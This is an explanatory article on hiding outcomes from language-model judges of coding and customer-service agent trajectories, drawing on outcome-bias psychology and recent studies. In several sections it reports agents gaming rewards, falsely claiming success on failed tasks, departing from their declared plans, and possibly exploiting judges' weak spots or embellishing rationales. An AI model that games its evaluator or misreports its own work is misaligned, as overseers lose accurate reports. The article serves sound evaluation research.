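# Hiding outcomes from language-model judges of agent trajectories and plans

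## Language-model judges and the reason for hiding outcomes

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores the work of another model. Developers turned to such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because fixed scoring formulas work poorly on open-ended tasks. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic arrangement as ŷ = J(x, C). The judge J receives the work x and some context C, such as a list of criteria or a reference answer, and returns a verdict ŷ, which can be a number, a preference between two candidates, or a written critique. A judge of this kind cannot look anything up, so the choice of what to include in x and C strongly influences the verdict.

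A judge's input can include or omit the outcome, meaning how the work turned out. An outcome-informed judge sees the work and its result, while an outcome-blind judge sees the work without the result and has to rate it on what the model knew and did at the time. The hope is that a blind judge will favor sound work over lucky work, and that models trained on its scores will learn to work soundly.

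### Agents and the records they leave

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Bench*, formalize a loop in which the model writes a plan for its next tool calls, a program runs them and returns the output, and the model uses that output to plan again. When the model signals that it has finished, or after 20 rounds, it writes a final answer. A coding agent's tools let it inspect and edit files, execute commands and run tests, and *SWE-Critix* (2026) calls the step-by-step record of this work a trajectory. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, represents the record as a goal, a series of steps and a final reply to the user. Each step consists of a thought, a tool call and an observation, which is the tool's output. Within this record, a plan is the list of steps the agent says it will take, written before it takes them. A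 rationale is the reason the agent writes down for a step, a plan or a decision.

Take a real bug from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. A form field for picking dates crashed when a request contained an enormous year. The bug belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such problems that grades each fix by running tests the agent never sees. Suppose a coding agent takes it on. It reads the code of the date field and reproduces the crash. It writes a plan: catch the overflow error, and treat the input like any other invalid date. It makes the edit, runs the project's existing tests and replies that it has fixed the bug. The record of this run can give the outcome away in five places:

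- the verdict of the hidden tests, which the benchmark's software adds once the run is over, as a pass or fail or as a reward of 1 or 0;
- the output of any tests the agent ran for itself, which sits in the middle of the record among the other tool outputs;
- the exit status, a field that records how the run ended, where a crash or a timeout points to failure;
- the final answer, here the patch (the code change itself), which a capable judge can check against the bug report;
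- the agent's own claim of success in its last message.

Some of these signals are poor evidence of the outcome they appear to reveal. In one evaluation of *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a program-repair system, all 495 runs had the exit status "Submitted", including 115 whose patches did not fix the bug. Agents' claims of success are even worse evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer-service tasks and found that agents claimed to have completed an action in 45% of their failed airline runs and 47% of their failed retail runs. Judges still rated transcripts with such claims 0.27 to 0.36 points more "completed", regardless of the actual outcome. A judge that cannot see the test verdict but can read the agent's last message therefore still has a signal about the outcome, and that signal is often false.

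Mohammadi uses the term "view" for the exact part of the record that a judge receives. Designers can cut the record down to an outcome-blind view in several ways, but none is trivial, because the tests an agent runs along the way are part of its process and can also predict its result.

What a judge sees is separate from the question it has to answer. A prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, instructs the model to read a trajectory, decide whether it completes the task, and end its answer with TRUE or FALSE. Without the test verdict, a judge given this prompt is predicting the outcome. Hiding the outcome does not turn that prediction into a process score, which rates how the agent did the work.

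### What the scores are for

The most familiar use of language-model judges is in benchmarks. MCP-Bench ran 20 models on 104 tasks. Fixed rules check whether tool calls were valid and ran without error, and a judge scores task completion, tool use and planning.

A judge can also pick the best of several runs. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, calculated that a perfect picker choosing among all the runs on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, would solve 98.9% of the tasks. In their scaling tests, their own judge ranked a successful run above a failed one in at most 78.3% of pairs. A judge used this way has to work without the test verdict, because anyone who had the verdict could pick a successful run without a judge.

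The third use is training, where hiding the outcome is a choice. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt with others at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. Designers can convey what they want to the model only through the reward. For coding agents, the reward usually comes from hidden tests and is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise, but a judge's score can be used instead. Kwok and colleagues used their judge this way and reported that learning was about 1.8 times as sample-efficient on robot tasks and 1.1 times on mathematics problems.

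Any reward can lead to reward hacking, which Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, defines as earning a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. Thaman compared two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, tuned mainly on examples, exploited such weaknesses in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. All of the training after the base model differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Replacing tests with a judge does not end the problem, because a judge's score is a learned reward, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists the exploitation of learned rewards alongside the exploitation of test suites.

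### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. The choice between them predates coding agents. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines them in reinforcement learning terms: process supervision reveals the reward at every step, and outcome supervision reveals only the total reward for the whole trajectory.

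Two studies of mathematics problems compared training on final answers with training on the steps of solutions. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one model only on whether its answers were right and another on full worked solutions written by people. The two models got similar shares of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%, but 19.8% of the first model's correct answers came from solutions with a faulty step, against 11.4% of the second's. One such solution correctly concluded that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but did so from the statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". Six months later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on single steps of harder problems. A scoring model trained on those labels picked a correct solution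 for 78.2% of the test problems, clearly beating one trained on final answers. They tested the model only for choosing among solutions and did no reinforcement learning with it.

Neither study blinded its graders. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators the reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the true final answer, on the grounds that it helped labelers sort out their own misunderstandings. Process supervision does not require outcome blindness, because a grader can score every step of a solution while knowing that its final answer is wrong.

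The 2022 paper does include an argument for going further. If the reward for an action depends only on an evaluation of that action, its later effects cannot raise the reward, so an agent gains nothing by, say, nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues described a "particularly pure version" of process-based feedback, in which the feedback never depends directly on outcomes. They offered this as a motivation but had not yet tested it. Later experience with step-scoring models has been mixed. According to *VeriGate* (2026), these models help training assign credit or blame to the right step, but a model that optimizes directly against them can learn to exploit their quirks.

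### Lucky passes and unlucky failures

The Django bug shows what can go wrong when the reward depends only on the outcome. The agent described above stops the crash and returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates. It fails because, as Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, the hidden test requires the exact text "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentions. Another agent could make a dozen careless edits, happen to produce "0-0-0", and get the full reward.

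Unsound work that succeeds is common enough to measure, and two studies measured different kinds of it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a large collection of training tasks. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests, 26.1% were wrong, and the team counted a patch as wrong only if it could run a script that exposed the error. Better tests would correct these recorded outcomes, but would not help when an agent reaches a correct patch through a haphazard process. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, used fixed rules and no language-model judge to compare 1,136 passing runs with other successful runs on the same tasks. They classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", marked by blind retries, missing checks or work done in a muddled order. That figure somewhat overstates how often the process was bad, because by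 the team's own breakdown about an eighth of the lucky runs took a valid but unusual route, and another third were partial fixes that weak tests failed to catch.

Outside programming, the same thing happens when an agent breaks procedure. In Mohammadi's example, an agent refunds the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible, and the customer receives the same reply as if it had checked. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) estimated that 27% to 78% of the successes reported on a customer-service benchmark concealed violations of this general sort, depending on the model and the type of task. A language-model judge that could see the task's correct solution decided which successes contained violations, so any errors it made affect the estimate.

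Sound work that fails its tests may be the larger problem for training. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the 2,001 tasks they checked had at least one test that rejects correct fixes. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified for the same defect, even though human reviewers had screened that benchmark to exclude it. When they had a model loosen the offending tests, 61% of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. Not all of these were good fixes, because loosening a test also lets some bad patches through. On tasks without the defect, 29% passed after forced loosening. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) notes that infrastructure noise and run-to-run variation can also distort reported scores.

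These errors affect the model's training. When the tests accept some correct patches and reject others, reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards details that nobody asked for. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on the original tasks, about a fifth of the groups that the model learned from came from tasks that had this flaw and that the model sometimes solved.

An alternative to hiding the outcome is to repair it, and some evidence supports this. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained on audited tasks solved 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points more on two benchmarks than models trained on the same number of original tasks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong-but-passing patches made no detectable difference. That may not be a reason to worry less about lucky passes, because the measure was again the share of hidden tests passed, which does not show whether the agents worked more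 soundly.

### What blinding has to achieve

Asking a judge to rate the process may not be enough if the judge can see the outcome. The judge may have outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out even when the rater knows what information was available at the time. Its process score would then partly repeat the test result, including any effect of luck.

Hiding the outcome deprives the judge of useful information, because results carry information about the work that produced them. Uesato et al. trained a scoring model only on whether final answers were right, and its ratings agreed with human labels of the individual steps 85% of the time, more often than with the labels it had trained on (77%). They warned that mathematics may be a special case, since bad steps there seldom lead to good answers. You et al. add that some facts about a run, such as the final state of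 a database, may never appear in its text, so a judge that sees only the text cannot recover them.

Whether blinding is worth this drawback depends on whether an outcome-blind judge measures the process better than a judge that sees the result, and on whether training on outcome-blind scores produces agents whose work is sounder. Testing the first requires a standard of soundness that does not itself come from the outcome, such as faults planted in known places or expert ratings, because a judge can agree with test verdicts just by guessing them well. Even if the blind judge does measure the process better, training on its scores may not produce sounder work. The judge may rate ordinary runs accurately and still have weak spots that an agent finds after thousands of attempts to raise its score. With the outcome hidden, the reward would not reflect that the bugs were no longer getting fixed.

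## How knowing the outcome changes a judgment of the decision

Psychologists have long studied outcome bias in people. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that researchers still cite. People rate successful decisions higher than failed ones, but that alone does not prove a bias, because success can be a fair sign that the decision maker knew something the rater does not. Baron and Hershey therefore told their subjects everything relevant that the decision maker had known, usually including the odds, and then added the result, so that raters would be making a mistake if their ratings still depended on it.

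Knowing the outcome can change a rating in two ways. First, it can change how probable the rater thinks the outcome was all along, and a failure that looks probable makes the decision look reckless. This is hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. He told people how a story ended and asked them what others who did not know the ending would have predicted. They gave the true ending a higher probability than those others actually did. Second, the outcome can change the rating directly, even when the rater's estimate of the odds doesn't change. Baron and Hershey fixed the odds because they were looking for this direct effect. In ordinary life the two effects can add up, since a rater may believe that a failure was foreseeable and also mark the decision down simply because it failed.

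### Five experiments on people

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. When the man survived, the students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85. When he died, they gave it −0.05, meaning they judged operating no better than not operating. Across all matched pairs, a good result raised ratings by an average of 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Each student rated both versions, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating, so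 the design probably understated the effect.

The bias appeared even among students who believed the outcome should not count. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should affect the rating. Seven said it should not, but their ratings still showed the bias. Four of the eight also said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

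Subjects could suspect that a doctor knew more than the story said. The third experiment left less room for that suspicion because it used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The average gap across such pairs was about 10 points. Even when the person turned a gamble down, subjects rated that decision about 5 points higher if the gamble would have lost than if it would have won.

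In the last experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of red, so the classmate who lost both draws had made a better decision than the one who won both. Yet when the classmate won both, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and only one became less willing. When the classmate lost both, three became more willing and 12 less. Each student read only one version, so they had no side-by-side comparison to suggest that the outcome mattered. A language-model judge that rates each run in a separate call is in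 a similar position.

Baron and Hershey could explain only part of the effect. They suspected that outcomes draw attention to certain arguments, so that a death on the operating table makes the risk of death stand out. When they had subjects rate the importance of each argument, the outcome shifted those ratings for only some kinds of decision. The effect was also smaller in some conditions. In the fourth experiment, a good result added about 3 points on the 60-point scale when subjects knew that the physician who chose the operation would not perform it, and Baron and Hershey excluded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count.

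### When an outcome is legitimate evidence

Baron and Hershey also offered the explanation that people overapply a sensible rule, since bad results often do come from bad decisions. A calculation shows when the rule holds. Suppose an agent must pick between a good tool that succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one that succeeds 60% of the time. A judge cannot see which tool the agent picked, and considers both equally likely until it learns how the run ended.

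Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with the good tool and 60% with the bad one, and is equally likely to have chosen either. A success is 1.5 times as likely with the good tool, so the odds that the agent chose well rise from even to 3 to 2, and the probability rises from 50% to 60%. A failure is four times as likely with the bad tool (40% against 10%), so the odds fall to 1 to 4 and the probability to 20%. A judge that ignored the result would therefore lose information about the agent's choice.

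If the judge instead has the full record, which shows that the agent picked the good tool, and also has both tools' success rates, a failure should not change the rating at all, because even the good tool fails 10% of the time. Most real judges fall somewhere in between. For example, a judge might read the record and assign a 90% probability that the agent used the good tool.

| What the judge knows about the choice | "Good choice" before the result | After a success | After a failure |
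|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| It was probably the good tool | 90% | 93% | 69% |
| It was certainly the good tool | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The more a judge already knows about a decision, the less the outcome should change the judgment. Baron and Hershey found that people rated decisions differently depending on the outcome even when they knew everything the decision-maker had known, in which case the outcome should have made no difference.

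Legal scholarship offers the best-developed argument for looking at outcomes. American courts often keep outcomes from juries for fear of hindsight bias. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat and turned out to be unarmed. A majority of the appeals court held that the jury should not learn that the driver was unarmed, because the officer had not known it when he fired. The dissenters replied that knowing he was unarmed could help the jury decide how he had moved and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that courts should admit such evidence more often than they do.

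Wittlin's test, which the two-tool example also used, compares how likely the outcome is after a bad decision with how likely it is after an acceptable one. If the two probabilities differ, the outcome is evidence about the decision. Wittlin's example has 200 decisions, half of them bad, in a world where 75% of good decisions end well and 75% of bad ones end badly. The probability that a decision was bad is 50% before the result is known, 75% after a bad result, and 25% after a good one.

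The argument also covers judgments about forecasts. Suppose a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry. Wittlin argues that the dry day is weak evidence of a poor forecast, but not if the person judging knows that the weather behaved in a way no meteorologist could have foreseen. For the dry day to count, it must suggest that the estimate was wrong, and a wrong estimate must suggest an unreasonable one. Earlier writers had held that the dry day should not count against the forecaster.

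Wittlin limits the argument in a way that brings it close to Baron and Hershey's. An outcome can help establish the facts behind a decision. For instance, finding burnt marijuana in a car supports an officer's claim to have smelled it before the search. But once the facts are settled, the outcome has no bearing on whether they made the decision reasonable. Wittlin also accepts that the bias is real and cites an experiment about a town deciding whether to take flood precautions. Most people who judged in advance thought the precautions unnecessary, but most who learned that a flood had followed found the town negligent for not taking them.

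The two positions are therefore compatible, and the difference between them in practice depends on how much the judge can see. A judge of an agent's trajectory is better placed than a jury, because the record contains the goal the agent received and the tool outputs it read. But the judge seldom knows the odds of success, since nobody records how often a particular kind of edit to Django's date field works. The judge can also overlook an error in a long record. If it rates the date-field patch as sound and then learns that the hidden tests failed, it should lower its rating to the extent that it may have missed a real flaw, but not because the patch failed to return the text "0-0-0", which was not in the bug report. The judge cannot tell which case applies if it learns only that the patch failed.

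Baron and Hershey mention that outcomes also deserve weight when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. A similar problem can arise when a language model is trained on a judge's scores, because training favors rationales that score well, whether or not they reflect how the model made its choice, and a rationale is easier to embellish than a result.

A judge that weighed evidence perfectly would never become less accurate by seeing more of it. The case for hiding outcomes therefore depends on evidence that actual judges give outcomes too much weight.

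### Early tests on language models

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychology experiments on Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1, GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat 70b, all now several generations old. One experiment dealt with hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility. According to Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, the models showed much larger effects than people did. But responsibility is an awkward measure here, because it can be reasonable to punish people more when they cause more harm, and a rater who does so has not necessarily misjudged the decision. Baron and Hershey deliberately avoided the word for this reason.

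Nakayashiki cites *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which found that models' judgments shifted in a way that suggests hindsight bias when the models saw a patient's complete timeline. Some of that shift could be legitimate, because a later entry in the record can be good evidence of what was wrong with the patient earlier. Using that entry is a mistake only when the question is what a doctor could have known at the time.

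*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CALM, a set of tests for bias in language-model judges. One of its 12 biases is "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is right. The paper gives the example of a solution that correctly concludes that 3.8 is larger than 3.11, but for the reason that 3.8 has fewer digits. For 500 mathematics and science questions, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer, with instructions to keep even the worse one factually correct. It then rewrote the better answer to make its logic chaotic, and six judges compared each pair again. The judges scored between 0.917 (ChatGPT) and 0.985 (Claude 3.5).

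It is unclear whether those scores are reassuring, because the paper contains two conflicting scoring rules. Under its general formula, a judge earns credit for keeping its verdict after the change. Under its description of this test, a judge earns credit for changing the verdict, since the scrambled answer should now lose. The judges caught the broken logic more than nine times in ten if the description is right, but missed it about as often if the general formula produced the scores. In either case, the judges could always see the final answers, so the test cannot show what hiding them would have changed.

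### Lessons written from chance outcomes

*Lessons from Luck* reports a more carefully controlled experiment, run in October 2026 on 11 recent models. It concerns agents that learn by writing a short lesson after each run and reading it before later runs. Nakayashiki tested whether bad luck in one run can affect the lesson and make the next decision worse.

The experiment used 256 invented "worlds". Each was a routine task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, with two interchangeable tools and a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki made the gap wide enough that one more result could not reverse the order. In a sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2%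 to 83.8%.

Nakayashiki then scripted four versions of a previous run in each world. The agent used either the better or the worse tool, and the tool either worked or returned a temporary error. A model read one version and wrote a lesson from it, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A new session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and a single note, and named the tool it would use first. The note could be the lesson, a lesson from the same choice with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact about the task, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki published the protocol before running the experiment, which produced 90,084 answers.

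After a chance failure of the better tool, models that read the lesson from that failure switched to the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. The rate was 0.4% for models that read either the irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run. All of these models knew about the failure and could see the log, in which the better tool was still clearly better. The lesson contained no new observation about the tools. Models that read the same lesson after a success picked the worse tool only 0.2% of the time, so the lesson mattered only in combination with the reported failure.

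Some of those switches were reasonable. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. Without that statement, a model could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken. To isolate the lesson's effect, Nakayashiki took the difference between the lesson and the irrelevant note after a failed run and subtracted the same difference after a successful run. On this measure, the lesson added 18.1 percentage points without the statement and 4.2 points with it. The 4.2 points are the better estimate of outright mistakes, because a failure in those worlds had no bearing on the next run, which puts the model in the bottom row of the two-tool table.

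Good luck had almost no effect. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, the models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The difference from bad luck may come from the instructions. ReasoningBank instructs the model to work out why a failed run failed, which presupposes that something was wrong with it, whereas after a lucky success the log still contains evidence against the worse tool. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation. In the scripts, the agent also gave a reason when it made the good choice but none when it made the bad one. The result is therefore weak evidence that a judge would recognize when a pass was due to luck.

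The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never picked the worse tool after a run with the better one, whether they had the matching lesson or the irrelevant note. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max picked the worse tool 39.1% of the time with the lesson and 4.3% with the irrelevant note. DeepSeek V4 Pro picked it 27.7% of the time with the lesson, and Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 between 10.5% and 16.9%; none of these five picked it with the note. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed increases of about 5 and 3 percentage points, which passed only one of the study's two statistical tests. If judges vary as much as these models do, outcome bias measured in one judge will be a poor guide to outcome bias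 in another.

General obedience to notes does not explain the pattern either. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never followed the bare order to use the worse tool, yet lessons from chance failures changed both models' choices. Asking the models to judge the decision by what was known beforehand when writing their lessons cut the rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one lesson-writing instruction for both results, with an explicit option to change nothing, cut it to 3.1%.

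*Lessons from Luck* measures how models write lessons, and no model in it rated a decision. Each model also read its own lessons, so the results cannot distinguish a bad lesson from a misreading of a fair one. In three lessons that Nakayashiki printed, a model advised switching tools after an error within a run, then wrongly applied that advice to its first choice in the next run. A model could give that advice and still consider the original decision sound. To measure outcome bias in a judge directly, an experimenter would have to give it the same trajectory with and without the test verdict and compare its process scores.

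## What is removed from the judge's input, and how

To compare a judge's scores with and without the outcome, an experimenter first has to decide which parts of the record to hide from the judge. Mohammadi points out that if two runs differ only in the hidden parts, the judge receives the same text for both and must give them the same score on average.

Removing a test verdict from the judge's input keeps it from influencing the judge directly, but if a step is removed too, the judge cannot detect a fault in it. Ghafouri (2026) calls such faults "view-blind" in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*. Designers therefore have to give the judge an input that leaves out the result but keeps enough of the work to rate.

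### Six views of one run

The Django run, in which a reasonable patch failed the hidden test for not returning "0-0-0", shows what each view would contain.

In the narrowest view, the judge would read only the bug report, the list of tools and the two planned steps: catch the overflow error, and treat the input like any other invalid date. It could judge whether the plan addresses the bug, whether the tools allow it and whether the order makes sense. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt of this kind, which asks whether the plan was a good strategy when the agent wrote it. But this agent planned after reading the code, and a judge without the code cannot check how the field treats other invalid dates. It also cannot know whether the agent did what it planned. In that paper, agents that were not forced to follow their plans carried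 out all the steps in order in only 12% to 25% of coding runs, depending on the model. That estimate is rough, because it comes from matching rules that agreed only modestly with human annotators on a different benchmark.

A judge can instead rate one step at a time, with the record cut off at that step. To rate the edit, it would see the bug report, the code, the crash, the plan and the edit itself, but not the test run that followed. This comes closest to what Baron and Hershey told their subjects before adding the result. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) built a judge of this type, although the people who checked its criticisms could read the whole run. This method works well for judging whether a step was reasonable at the time. It works less well for exploratory work, because the judge may criticize the agent for skipping a check that the agent makes two steps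 later. The cutoff hides only what came after the step, so a judge rating the agent's last step would still see the results of the agent's own tests.

A judge given the whole trajectory without the verdict sees everything except the hidden test result and the exit status, which the benchmark's software adds at the end. It can rate the run as a whole because it sees whether the agent reproduced the crash before fixing it, whether it tested the edit, and how it responded to errors. "0-0-0" does not appear in this view, so the accident that failed the patch cannot lower the score. However, the judge still sees the patch, and a capable judge may form its own opinion of whether it works and rate the process accordingly.

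A stricter version replaces every tool output with a placeholder such as "output withheld". The judge would see that the agent opened a file, ran a script, edited the code and ran the tests, but not what any of these commands returned. It could still rate the choice and order of actions, but it couldn't tell whether the script reproduced the crash or whether the agent overlooked a warning in the test output.

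A designer can also give the judge a single decision and its rationale, without the result. In this example, the judge would see the agent's choice to return the submitted values and its explanation that the field already does this for other invalid dates. The judge can assess whether the reason supports the choice, but it cannot check the facts unless it also sees the code, and it cannot tell whether the agent acted on the reason it gave.

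By contrast, a judge that sees only the request and the final reply gets the agent's claim about the outcome but not the process. For the Django run, it would see the bug report and a message saying that the bug is fixed. Mohammadi tested such a judge by planting faults in correct customer-service runs. The judge did not detect the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it gave the same verdict on the correct run in all 151 pairs that Mohammadi could compare. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

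Ghafouri measured what each part of the record contributes, starting from 193 correct runs in a simulated hospital record system and making 416 copies with one clinical error each, such as a skipped laboratory check or a tenfold dose. Six judges then rated the originals and the copies separately. In the table, discrimination is the share of faulty runs the judges flagged minus the share of matching correct runs they flagged, so 0 means they could not tell the two apart and 1 means they flagged every faulty run and no correct ones.

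| What the judge received | Discrimination, final answer unchanged by the error | Discrimination, final answer changed by the error | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus tool outputs | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

From the tool calls alone, judges caught many of the errors that left the answer unchanged. But without the tool outputs, they had little to check the answer against and flagged more than a third of the correct runs. The agent's reasoning did not help overall and reduced discrimination on misreported clinical values by 0.18, perhaps because it repeated the wrong value as fact. Deleting tool outputs to hide a result therefore also removes evidence that judges need, at least for planted errors like these.

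### A procedure for blinding a judge

The steps below combine practices from several studies.

1. List everything in the record that carries the outcome, from the hidden test's verdict to the agent's closing claim. The list should also cover material from outside the run, such as a reviewer's note or a reference solution that the judge could compare with the patch.

2. Cut each item, replace it, or keep it on purpose. The verdict and the exit status can usually go at little cost. The output of the agent's own tests is harder, because the agent acted on it and a judge may need it to rate what the agent did next. Placeholders must read the same in successful and failed runs. If a program strips error messages only from failed runs, the gaps give the result away.

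3. Fix the rubric in advance, and make it ask about quality and not success. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, who compared four evidence conditions on test-writing agents, had their judges rate qualities such as grounding and specificity and never asked for a prediction. The question matters even when the view stays the same. Mohammadi's judge, shown every step but asked only about the reply, had a discrimination of 0.69 on the faults that left the reply unchanged, against 1.00 when told to check each step.

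4. Run the same judge on paired versions of each trajectory, one without a verdict, one marked "passed" and one marked "failed". Each version needs its own call, and each call needs repeating so that random variation does not look like an effect. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, took the majority verdict of three runs per version.

5. Check whether the scores move with the outcome. If a run gets 6 out of 10 without a verdict, 7 with "passed" and 4 with "failed", three points depend on the stated result. Some of that movement may be reasonable, since a judge that learns of a failure may suspect that it missed a flaw. Then compare the blind scores of runs that really passed and runs that really failed. A gap between them does not prove a leak, because sound work succeeds more often. To test for one, change only the suspected leak, such as the sentence "all tests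 pass", and score the run again.

Redaction is often partial, because traces of the result appear throughout the record. In the Django run, the last tool output and the agent's own "all tests pass" both suggest the result even when the verdict is hidden. Deleting the tool outputs leaves the judge with the agent's account, which may be false, and no evidence to check it against. Yan and colleagues warn that a score that holds up after this deletion may be based on the agent's self-report. Deleting the agent's comments too leaves little except a list of commands and edits. Ghafouri's figures support keeping the tool outputs, even though the judge can then partly infer the result. Unless the rubric covers the agent's honesty, less is lost by deleting its closing claim, because the steps already show most of what the agent says there about the process.

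### Removing the outcome or telling the judge to ignore it

It would be simpler to leave the outcome in and tell the judge to disregard it. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can set information aside like this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave two models that are now old, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus one that mentioned neither. The answer to that last version showed what the model would decide without knowing the person's race or gender.

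The researchers measured each answer's distance from this blind answer as the difference in the log-odds of "yes" against "no". On this scale, a distance of 1.34 means the odds changed by a factor of almost four.

| What the model received along with race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B: distance from blind answer | GPT-4.1: distance from blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
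| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The question of what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every attempt to make the models ignore the information moved their answers further from the answers they gave without it. The instructions partly reduced the average advantage the models gave to particular groups, so someone who checked only group averages might have concluded that the instructions worked. In individual cases, the models sometimes overcorrected. On one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favored male applicants by default but disfavored them when asked what it would have decided without knowing their gender.

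The redacted version in the last row is the most relevant to judges. The conversation first presented the full scenario and then a version without race or gender, as if the model had written it. The user asked the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to consider only the redacted text. Race and gender no longer had a significant average effect, but with the original still in the conversation, the answers were far from those of a model given only the redacted text.

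Christian and Mazor addressed this problem by giving each model a tool for sending a prompt to a new instance of itself, which starts without any of the earlier conversation. When they gave the models the answer from a properly blinded copy, both models mostly adopted it. The models' final answers were then closer to the blind answers than when they had the same instructions but no copy, and no longer significantly favored or disfavored any group.

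The models were less reliable when they had to manage the blinding themselves. Even when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 called a copy of itself only 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. GPT-4.1's calls never stated the person's race or gender, but a third of them included gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's. A model that redacts a trajectory could make a similar mistake, deleting a test result but leaving a later remark such as "now that this works". It is safer to redact with fixed rules, or at least to check the redacted text.

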